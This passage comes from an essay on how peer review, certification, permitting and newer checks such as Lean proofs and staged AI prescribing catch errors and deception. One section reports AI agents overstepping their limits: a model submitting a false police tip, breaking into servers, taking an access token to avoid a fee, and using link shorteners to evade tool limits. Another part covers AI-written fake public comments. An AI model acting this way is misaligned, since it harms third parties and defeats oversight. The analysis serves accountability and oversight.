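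The best measurements of accuracy come from *DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues. Nineteen specialists picked 102 passages from real impact statements and wrote instructions for drafting each one from its original sources. Three AI agents produced five drafts per task. AI judges scored every draft from 1 to 5, where 3 means partly correct and 4 mostly correct. The specialists then scored each agent's best draft on 25 of the tasks.

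| Agent | Accuracy (AI judges) | Clarity (AI judges) | Overall, best drafts only (specialists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Codex CLI | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini CLI | 2.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

OpenAI helped to run the study, but a rival's agent came first, so favouritism is unlikely. The models date from 2025 and newer ones should score higher, but the gap between the first two columns may remain. All three agents wrote more clearly than accurately, so an official who judges a draft by how well it reads will trust it too much.

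The time savings are modest so far. The specialists thought AI agents could cut the time to draft a section by up to about 15%. A typical impact statement takes 26 months, and drafting is only part of that, so the total saving would be less than about four months.

The laboratory reports that AI cut the time needed to sort comments by an average of 94%, and says the tool classified them much as specialists did. But another of its reports includes a comment that the AI divided and categorised badly. Average agreement with specialists isn't quite the right test, because a tool at Los Alamos that filed nearly every letter correctly but lost the ones about wildfire would have scored very well.

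Invented references have reached permitting too. Lauren Schramm, an environmental consultant, told a professional conference in May 2026 that agencies were already receiving AI-generated reports with fabricated citations, wrong regulations and generic text that could describe any site. *Beyond the hype* (Schramm, 2026) names no project, so it is unclear how common such reports are or how many got past review. Schramm also expects AI to help opponents of projects, because it can search a whole file for contradictions and unsupported conclusions. It might find problems like the zeros at Mount Hope.

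Better-documented examples come from people objecting to projects. English councils report AI-written objections that cite made-up policies or court cases, according to the Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. In Australia, journalists reported that an anti-wind-farm group's submissions referred to government agencies that didn't exist. One resident in the English Midlands sent more than 500 emails against a housing scheme, apparently all written by AI. They included an error-filled 160-page report on a 35-page transport statement, according to *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. A planner who takes comments seriously has to read much of this, which leaves less time for the application.

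Sometimes the objectors are invented as well. In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*, Murray describes how the head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub from neighbours who did not exist. Supporters have faced similar accusations. New Mexico officials learned that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on air permits for a data centre may have been fraudulent, after residents found their own names on letters of support, according to News From The States. The 42 are only the comments that somebody reported, so the count could miss any submitted under invented names.

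This undermines one of the more promising uses of AI. A consultant quoted by the law firm Saul Ewing (2025) describes tools that would find a concern the agency had dismissed but that "comes up over and over again" in public comments. Once one person can raise a concern 500 times, repetition is a poor measure of how many people share it. Britain's Planning Inspectorate asks people to disclose when AI has created or substantially changed their evidence (*Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*). Honest people will comply, which will help inspectors find careless errors but do little to expose comments from invented neighbours.

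### When delay is a disagreement

A patient who takes a new drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. But the neighbours of a mine or a bridge live with the dust or the trucks, while much of the benefit goes elsewhere. Even if an AI system had forecast the truck traffic at Bayonne perfectly, the port's operators would still have wanted the ships, and the people living beside the road would still have objected.

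Some of the delay in permitting therefore comes from bargaining over who pays. A detection rate doesn't apply to this bargaining because there is no error to detect, and better drafts won't shorten it much. The bargaining may also be unfair, since a wealthy landowner can afford a longer lawsuit than a poor neighbourhood.

Reformers take the agencies' win rate in court as evidence that most lawsuits hold up lawful projects and frighten officials into writing thousands of defensive pages. Defenders can answer that agencies win because the threat of a lawsuit makes them careful. The win rate fits both accounts. The Center for Progressive Reform also says that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The two sides disagree about delay partly because they are talking about different projects. Most decisions pass quickly, while large wind farms often end up in court.

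Policy has moved towards the reformers. The Council on Environmental Quality finalized the repeal of its NEPA regulations in early 2026, according to Eos' *Plan to End NEPA’s “Regulatory Reign of Terror” Is Finalized*. Agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed study, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). Keith Rushing of Earthjustice, a group that sues over environmental approvals, argues that Americans are losing their power to weigh in on projects near them (Rushing, 2026, *How Your Right to Know about Polluting Projects is Under Attack*). The administration has proposed cutting the opportunities for public input on federal oil and gas lease sales by nearly 90%, according to Inside Climate News' *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned*.

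An exclusion removes the review as well as the wait, so it is a bigger step than a deadline. It also finally allows a proper comparison. Agencies could randomly choose a few dozen newly excluded projects, study them in full anyway, and count how often the findings would have changed the decision.

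## How deception has been exposed

Phase 3 trials and planted-error tests mostly deal with honest mistakes. Evidence on how well checks catch deception comes mainly from individual cases. Looking at what was false in each case, which checks it passed and what exposed it can suggest whether the checkers needed more time, better access to the underlying records, or more independence from the people they were checking.

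### Raw records at an anaesthesia journal

Clinical trial reports normally give averages for each group of patients, and editors have to trust that these came from real people. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes what happened when the journal also asked for individual patients' data.

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and an editor of *Anaesthesia*, assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with one row per patient, and searched it for impossible values, copied blocks and repeated sequences of numbers. He called a trial a "zombie" if its data were flawed enough that he would have expected a retraction had the flaws been found after publication.

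| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlisle had the patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| He had only the manuscript and other documents | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The comparison is slightly unfair because Carlisle at first requested records only for trials that already looked suspicious, but these were just 16 of the 153. From early 2019 the journal requested records for every trial from seven countries that sent it many papers. In trials from five of these countries, which supplied more than half of the total, the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 7% (12 of 179) before the change to 38% (44 of 115) after it. Unless authors suddenly became much less honest in 2019, the journal had been missing about five in six trials with false data.

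Carlisle counted wrong calculations as "false" data, as well as fraud, and the journal published two of the trials after helping the authors correct what looked like minor, unintentional errors. He worked alone, knew which country each trial came from, and admits that the zombie label records his opinion. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* overstates his finding by describing the 26% as entirely fabricated, because his label covers incompetence as well as lying.

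Time alone did little to keep one trial with false data out of print. The journal provisionally accepted the trial in September 2018 and published it in March 2019, after five revisions. Carlisle, who edited it himself, saw the patient records only after publication. When he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found copied segments.

Even with access to the data, detecting deception took hours of work. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet, six times as long as a typical reviewer spends on a first review. He had another trial's records from early on but didn't notice the repeated sequences in them until the fourth revision. The authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

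Carlisle had earlier become known for a test that needs only the published averages. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups should differ in traits such as age and weight by roughly as much as chance predicts. He applied the test to one researcher's trials in 2012, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. But at *Anaesthesia*, 84% of the trials with false data passed the test. Someone inventing data has to make only about five pairs of averages look plausible, whereas a spreadsheet contains thousands of values. The test can also flag honest mistakes, as it did with PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet that was retracted as a result. Carlisle says it was the only case he had found until then that wasn't caused by deceit.

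Some of these trials were published even after being rejected. At least 24 of those with false data later appeared in print, all but three in other journals, and 15 of the 24 were zombies. Confidentiality rules stopped Carlisle from warning other editors before publication.

### Surgisphere

In May 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published studies of COVID-19 patients based on a database from Surgisphere, a small American company. The *Lancet* paper claimed to cover 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that 18.0% of patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those who took neither hydroxychloroquine nor the related drug chloroquine. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

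The studies had got past prominent co-authors, two sets of reviewers and the editors of two of the most demanding medical journals. Scrutiny from readers led to the *Lancet* paper's retraction in less than two weeks. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking for the data, and journalists noticed that the paper reported more deaths in Australia than the government had recorded. The co-authors then commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the records. Both journals retracted the papers on 4 June, within an hour of each other.

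Carlisle points out that all but one of the authors had no access to the patient data. He calls it illogical for them to say they could "no longer vouch" for its truth, since they had never been able to. Nobody has shown publicly how the figures came about, so fabrication remains an inference, but it is a strong one because a company with genuine records had every reason to let an auditor see them.

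Longer peer review would have made no difference if the reviewers still hadn't asked for the database. Outsiders raised doubts because they could compare the paper's figures with their own, and the demand for access to the database resolved those doubts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its certification work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

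Engineering error was part of the cause. Boeing relied on one sensor and assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and considered the outcome catastrophic. The House transportation committee investigated and reported in 2020 that at least four Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives knew of this result and never told the agency.

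Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group believed that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to ordinary low-speed flight. The group therefore left MCAS out of its training report, and the airlines' manuals didn't mention it. Boeing had a financial reason to keep the training light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

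The FAA had plenty of time during the five years of certification, but it lacked the simulator result and an accurate description of the software, both of which Boeing had. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had access to at least the simulator result, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries.

The fatal crashes exposed the fault. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more over the life of the fleet, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

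### The MIT paper on AI and materials

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper on how AI had changed research at a large company. The student claimed that teams using an AI tool created 44% more materials than other teams, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. Two leading MIT economists praised the paper. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service cited it while it was still unpublished.

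In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew materials science took his doubts about the paper to the two economists, and they alerted MIT, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. The university began a confidential review in February. In May it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and it asked the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to withdraw the paper, which was under review there. MIT hasn't released its findings, citing student privacy law, so it has not said publicly whether the student invented the data.

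The journal's slow review helped here because doubts surfaced before a decision, and the journal never approved the paper. But the delay helped only because the paper was already public and a specialist could read it. It did not stop central bankers from citing the preprint during the review. A confidential drug application has no outside readers during a four-month wait.

### What the first checkers lacked

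| Case | Checks that missed the falsehood | What exposed it | What the checkers had lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anaesthesia* trial published in 2019 | Six months of editing, five revisions | An editor sorting the patient records | Access |
| Surgisphere | Co-authors and reviewers at two journals | Readers' own figures, then a demand for the data | Access |
| 737 MAX | Five years of certification | Two crashes | Access and independence |
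| MIT paper | Two senior economists | A scientist from the field it described | Specialist knowledge and independence |

Some cases also needed more examination time, as Carlisle's 24 hours show, but none needed a longer queue. The 737 MAX is the hardest to classify, because certification missed a problem that then appeared on passenger flights. A longer test programme might have produced the same malfunction safely, but only if the tests had been realistic. American accident investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests of an MCAS malfunction left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

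### When an AI system makes the false submission

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its AI model, Claude, took on real websites without anyone at the company intending them, the most striking of which concerned a murder.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, and filled in and submitted the tip form. The tip claimed a sighting of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The page contained no description. The model's instructions banned logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting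 forms.

The tip went to spam, and no detective received it. Police haven't explained why, so it's unclear whether the filter reacted to something suspicious or the city was lucky. Anthropic, not the filter, exposed the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs on 28 September. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they found the tip in the site's records only after that, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Of the 81 days between the tip and the warning, 72 passed before Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police called the delay unacceptable.

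Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) gives details of several other episodes in the same report. Most of them don't count as deception, which requires a falsehood meant to get past a check:

| What Claude did | Deception, error or neither? |
|---|---|
| Invented a sighting for the police form | Probably neither: a false statement, but apparently sample text with no further aim |
| Submitted forms on another government site when it should have stopped | Probably error |
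| Used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server | Neither: a break-in with no false statement |
| Took an access token from a state agency's dashboard and queried its database without paying the fee | Neither: it evaded a check without lying |
| Used link-shortening services to get round limits in its web-reading tool | Possibly deception, if the short links hid where they led |

Anthropic's explanation of the tip, that Claude was only producing example content, is the most likely one, although it suits the company, which also holds the logs. The model left the contact fields empty, and misleading detectives would not have helped with the task. But the motive would have made no difference to a detective who followed up the tip. Checking only for signs of cheating would miss this kind of falsehood.

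The company attributes most of the other behaviour to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around obstacles when it can't finish a task as given. Persistence is more worrying for approval processes than a stray tip, because a failed check is also an obstacle. An agent told to get a permit application accepted might treat a missing groundwater survey the way Claude treated the fee.

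#### Finding incidents in the logs

Anthropic also had trouble finding more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but human error in configuring the tests gave them the opportunity to break in.

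An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four incidents. Anthropic discovered the fourth in August 2026, after it had begun assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and noticed a batch that the search had missed. The incident dated from January, so the record had been available to the company for seven months without anyone examining it properly. The prospect of outside inspection led to the discovery before METR had inspected anything.

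Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe. It published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the police tip. Even a thorough search mostly finds what people have thought to look for, and this one was aimed at break-ins, so a false statement on a public form may not have counted.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the October disclosures showed the need for independent verification. His organisation would benefit from that, but the METR episode supports his claim.

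### How AI differs from a human fraudster

Fraudulent researchers copy blocks of rows because inventing thousands of plausible numbers is tedious, and copied rows are one of the things Carlisle looks for. The spreadsheet for the zombie trial he published had 536 rows and 91 columns, or nearly 49,000 cells. An AI system can fill that many cells without copying any.

In 2023 three Italian eye researchers had GPT-4 invent data for a trial of two cornea operations. It produced hundreds of fake patients whose results favoured one operation. Two biostatisticians who examined the file found names that didn't match the patients' sex, and no relation between eye measurements before and after surgery. A newer model would probably avoid both mistakes, particularly if its user described how statisticians look for fakes. Seeing a trial's spreadsheet would then protect a journal less than it did in 2019,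 unless somebody compared the rows with hospital records.

Copies of one model can also share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each produce a dataset, and one human researcher in 100 cheats. About ten datasets will be false, and catching one cheat reveals little about the other nine. Now suppose all the laboratories use the same AI system, and there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden tendency to invent missing values. The expected number of false datasets is still ten, but there will usually be none and occasionally 1,000. If the system does have the flaw, a second laboratory that repeats an analysis with it would confirm the false result.

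If the shared flaw affects every dataset, inspectors can expose them all by carefully auditing one. Developers can also search a model's logs, as Anthropic did, which they can't do with a human fraudster's memory. However, if the flaw appears only under certain conditions, an audit under other conditions will miss it.

Random inspections can discourage a researcher who fears exposure, but they give an AI agent no comparable reason to be honest, because it has no career or licence to lose. Deterrence has to target the company that trains the model and the person who submits its output. Both can plausibly say they didn't know about the deception, so penalties will work better if they also cover failing to check. Developers can try to train models not to deceive, but Anthropic acknowledges that alignment training is not yet sufficient by itself.

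The contrast with people is easy to exaggerate, since the researcher with 172 retractions evidently wasn't deterred either. AI's larger effect is to make fabrication faster, which may tempt someone who would never have spent weeks inventing a trial but can now do it in an afternoon.

### Trials measure bodies

Drug trials address some of these worries because they measure what happens to patients, which a persuasive description of a drug can't change. If an AI system falsely predicts that a molecule will prevent heart attacks, patients who take it will still have heart attacks, as they did on torcetrapib. Researchers don't need to establish whether the prediction was a lie, a mistake or a quirk of training.

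While readers were questioning the Surgisphere paper in the *Lancet*, doctors in the British RECOVERY trial were giving hydroxychloroquine to randomly chosen hospital patients. Within 28 days, 27.0% of them had died, compared with 25.0% of those on usual care, a difference that could easily be chance. The drug didn't help, but the trial found no sign of the doubled death rate reported in the paper. Nobody had to prove that Surgisphere's data were false before RECOVERY could produce this result.

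This protection depends on honest records. Carlisle examined manuscripts reporting trials in patients, and some contained invented patient data. A large blinded trial is much harder to corrupt than a small one. If an employee at one of 40 participating hospitals invents results without knowing who received the drug, the false data will slightly blur the difference between the groups, but they can favour the drug only by luck. Someone who handles the combined data and knows which patients received the drug could produce any result. If companies give that job to an AI system, inspectors should check its work against hospital records most carefully.

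A trial also can't correct a falsehood if the falsehood stops the trial. The World Health Organization's pause lasted only about a week because readers acted quickly. Outside medicine, there is often no equivalent test. A theoretical paper has no patients whose results could contradict it, and a permit applicant's forecast of groundwater levels may not be checked against measurements until the mine is open.

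### The deceptions nobody has found

Known cases are a biased sample because they include only deceptions that somebody exposed. Surgisphere and the MIT paper attracted expert readers because their claims were important. A similar fabrication in an obscure journal might have gone unquestioned. The sample may also make access to records look more effective than it is, since it leaves out false records that can survive close inspection.

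Routine requests for data reduce the first bias, because they cover papers that nobody suspects, but they can't correct the second. *Anaesthesia* has continued to make such requests. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, between June 2023 and February 2024, the journal asked for patient data and statistical code for every trial that it sent to reviewers.

Other estimates vary with the method. One figure in the *TRACT checklist* article puts the share of researchers who have been involved in misconduct at about 2%. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a screening of 374 trials in Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, in which 95 were judged too untrustworthy to use. Removing them changed 14 of the 18 reviews. A trial can be untrustworthy without being fraudulent, so these figures don't contradict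 each other, but neither measures the rate of deception.

A clean result is no easier to interpret. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* found no evidence of widespread non-random allocation in trials from spine journals, and suggested that readers could generally assume the trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objects that published figures can reveal a problem but only an investigation can determine whether fraud caused it. The method also relies on summary data, and most of the false trials at *Anaesthesia* passed a similar test.

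Carlisle doesn't claim to have found all the false data. Three trials by the same authors included some of the same patients, with details such as age or height altered. He noticed only when he compared the three spreadsheets side by side while writing his paper. He knows he missed false data in other trials because he sometimes found more on a second or third look.

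## Checks that could replace delay

Carlisle's method took him more than a day on one spreadsheet, and it works only when there are records to inspect. Other checks might catch errors with less labour or less waiting. A computer can verify a proof, a regulator can release a product to a few people first, a simulation can replace a test, and officials can approve early and correct their mistakes later. Each catches some of the errors that a slow process would catch, but misses others.

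### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and skip the steps they think a reader can fill in. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes out every step as code. A small program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the axioms or from an earlier result, regardless of who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because the kernel will reject any nonsense they produce, and they can try again.

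The Kepler conjecture shows how slow human checking can be. Kepler guessed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 300 pages of text with extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check, which his team finished in 2014.

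The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, took far less time to check. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, found it with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line a second would need about 4,700 hours to read it, or more than two years of full-time work. Lean's developers and users certified it as correct the next day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

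Most of the computing took only hours. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks as they finished on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 parts of the proof had compiled by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's kernel had rechecked them by about 18:17. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after running for less than 28 minutes.

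The comparison with Hales is slightly unfair, because his referees received prose and calculations while Alpöge supplied a formal proof from the start. Formalizing a proof used to be slow work, and it took Hales's team 11 years. Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Andrew Wiles's original proof of that theorem had taken months to verify. That review was useful, because a referee's questions in 1993 exposed a serious gap in the first version, which Wiles needed about a year to repair. But a proof assistant would also have caught the gap.

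#### What people still have to check

A proof assistant's kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what its readers think. Lean's community therefore checked that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. To check that the code proved the vetted statement, volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with the theorem Alpöge had proved.

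To guard against deception, the volunteers also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

People have to read only the twenty or so lines that state the release's main results, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains clause by clause. The line for the Riemann hypothesis comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll's peer-reviewed *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described that formal statement 16 months before the release, so nobody wrote it to suit this proof.

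The release also included three statements about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which needed fresh checking. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is *more than* 0. If the condition were "at least 0", they would also cover zeros whose real part is exactly 0, and would be false.

That slip would do little damage, because nobody could then prove the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If no number could meet all its conditions, every kernel would accept a one-line proof that established nothing.

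Users have also overstated what their Lean files contain. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* includes a discussion of an earlier project presented as a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. After others pointed out problems, its author conceded that the first version had been closer to a sketch and offered a rebuilt one that compiled cleanly. But code that compiles cleanly can still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

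### Proofs about software

Programmers often look for faults by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing can miss a fault that only a few unusual inputs trigger, whereas a proof covers every input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The team turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that each test program would finish without crashing on any input below 64 megabytes, sometimes after fixing a bug. Before AI could do this work, experts had spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4.

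Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One, in a widely used library called libexpat, could make a program write outside its allotted memory. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years, which makes this a rare case of examination catching what long observation had not.

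The guarantees for the 123 libraries are limited to 239 *entry points*, the places where a test calls a library, within a model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They don't cover code that no test reaches. Most phones and servers use other chips, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The test programs also ran a single thread, but some of the worst faults appear only when several threads share memory.

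A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. For zlib, a common compression method, the team also proved that the Linux kernel's version follows the published standard. That is a much stronger result, but it requires a precise standard, which most software doesn't have.

A proof assistant could check even less in science outside mathematics. It could confirm that a trial's statistical program follows the trial plan, but not that the patients existed. Ma proposes a looser substitute called a *blueprint*, which records a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions as linked parts. A reviewer could then check one link at a time instead of reconstructing the argument from prose. Ma has built a prototype, which journals could test by planting errors in papers and giving the blueprint to only half of the reviewers.

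### Staged release

*Staged release* is approval under close checks that loosen as results come in. It suits products whose faults show up quickly and do limited harm.

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

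The company has also limited what can go wrong by letting the AI choose only from approved topical treatments and excluding severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The formula for rare side effects in a trial also gives the chance that at least one case of an error turns up among the early patients:

| How often the error occurs | Chance of a case in the first 100 patients | Chance of a case in the first 500 |
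|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 200 | 39% | 92% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 22% |

So the first stage will probably miss an error that occurs once in 200 prescriptions, while the first two stages together will probably include one. Seeing no errors in 100 patients would rule out only error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. The table also assumes that doctors recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, the first stage's chance of catching an error drops from 39% to 22%.

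Errors may be hard to recognise. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, a doctor would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, and an error that occurs once in 200 could easily be mistaken for a difference of opinion. It would help to know how often two doctors agree about the same patients.

The weekly sample is a much weaker check. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and a doctor reads 20 of them. An error that occurs once in 200 prescriptions would happen about once a week, and the doctor would see one about every ten weeks. By then about ten patients would have had the wrong cream, which is tolerable when the cream is for mild acne, but ten wrong prescriptions for a blood thinner would not be.

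More reviewing wouldn't catch every kind of mistake. If a patient forgets to mention a pregnancy, the doctor reads the same incomplete answers as the AI. A skin reaction that takes three months to develop won't be visible on the day of the review. And when the company updates the model, the reviews of the first 500 patients are evidence only about the old version.

#### The prescription-renewal pilot

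Utah has more experience with Doctronic, an AI service that has renewed existing prescriptions since January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service covers about 190 medicines. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal is sent, and the next 1,000 afterwards. If one request in 200 led to an error, the first 250 would have a 71% chance of including at least one.

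Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents on record posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. These are good signs, but the requests the AI didn't complete may have been harder, so the agreement rate could fall if it handled more of them.

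Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked in April for the programme's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the state, which gets monthly reports, could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets. The main advantage of staged release is that a small pilot is much easier to stop than a product thousands of people rely on.

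The state doesn't regard the later stages as equivalent to a doctor's approval. Under a draft law from November 2026, a review is "meaningful" only if a clinician judges the output for that patient before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or having too little time to judge each case doesn't count, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Systems without meaningful review could operate only under a temporary agreement with regular audits.

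There isn't much of a federal check behind the state's, either. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. In July the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Simulation in place of tests

In a simulation, researchers fit a model to data from earlier patients and use it to predict what a test on new patients would find. This saves the time the test would take, but it works only if the earlier patients resemble the new ones in the ways that affect the result.

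The FDA asks whether a model is credible for a particular decision, an approach Epstein and Niazi endorse in the Petrie-Flom Center article. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models sets out the steps. A company states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The company then rates the risk, plans and runs tests of the model, and documents whether the model was good enough for that role.

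The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model identifies patients who don't need to stay in hospital after a dose. That decision relies on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. Staff also measure a sample of the vials, which makes the model's mistakes less dangerous.

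The guidance covers models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not those that companies use only to discover drugs. It is uncertain how quickly the FDA will develop the guidance further. Bilodeau (2026) reported in July, in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer.

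#### Where simulation has worked

In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps. Researchers understand well how insulin and food change blood sugar and can measure the change within minutes, so they could compare the model's predictions with a lot of patient data. Companies still had to test the software in people afterwards.

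Predicting whether a drug prevents heart attacks or prolongs life is much harder. In the nearest large test, which used patients' insurance claims rather than a simulation, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomised trials. This is similar to what a company does when it builds a synthetic control arm. The correlation between their results and the trials' was 0.93 for the half of the trials they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other half. So patient records can sometimes replace a comparison group, but only if they contain the right patients, doses and outcomes.

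#### What validation would take

Suppose a regulator will accept a model's prediction that a drug works, in place of a phase 3 trial, if at most 5% of such predictions are wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the regulator would need to see about 60 drugs with such predictions go through phase 3 without a failure. Only 55% of programmes succeed in phase 3, so a model that met this standard would be far better than companies are now at picking drugs that work.

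The company would also have to register its predictions before the trial results came out, because a model's training data may include the results of old trials. The company couldn't leave out drugs it later dropped. Sixty results might accumulate within a few years across all diseases, but they might take decades for osteoporosis, which has two drugs in late-stage development.

Sixty successes with familiar kinds of drug would still be weak evidence that simulation works for a new kind. A model built on the medical knowledge of 2005 would probably have predicted that torcetrapib would work, because the drug changed cholesterol in a way that was thought to protect the heart. Simulation is therefore most useful for known mechanisms, such as how the body absorbs a drug or which dose is too high, and least useful for finding out that a theory of the disease is wrong, which is one of the main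 things phase 3 trials reveal.

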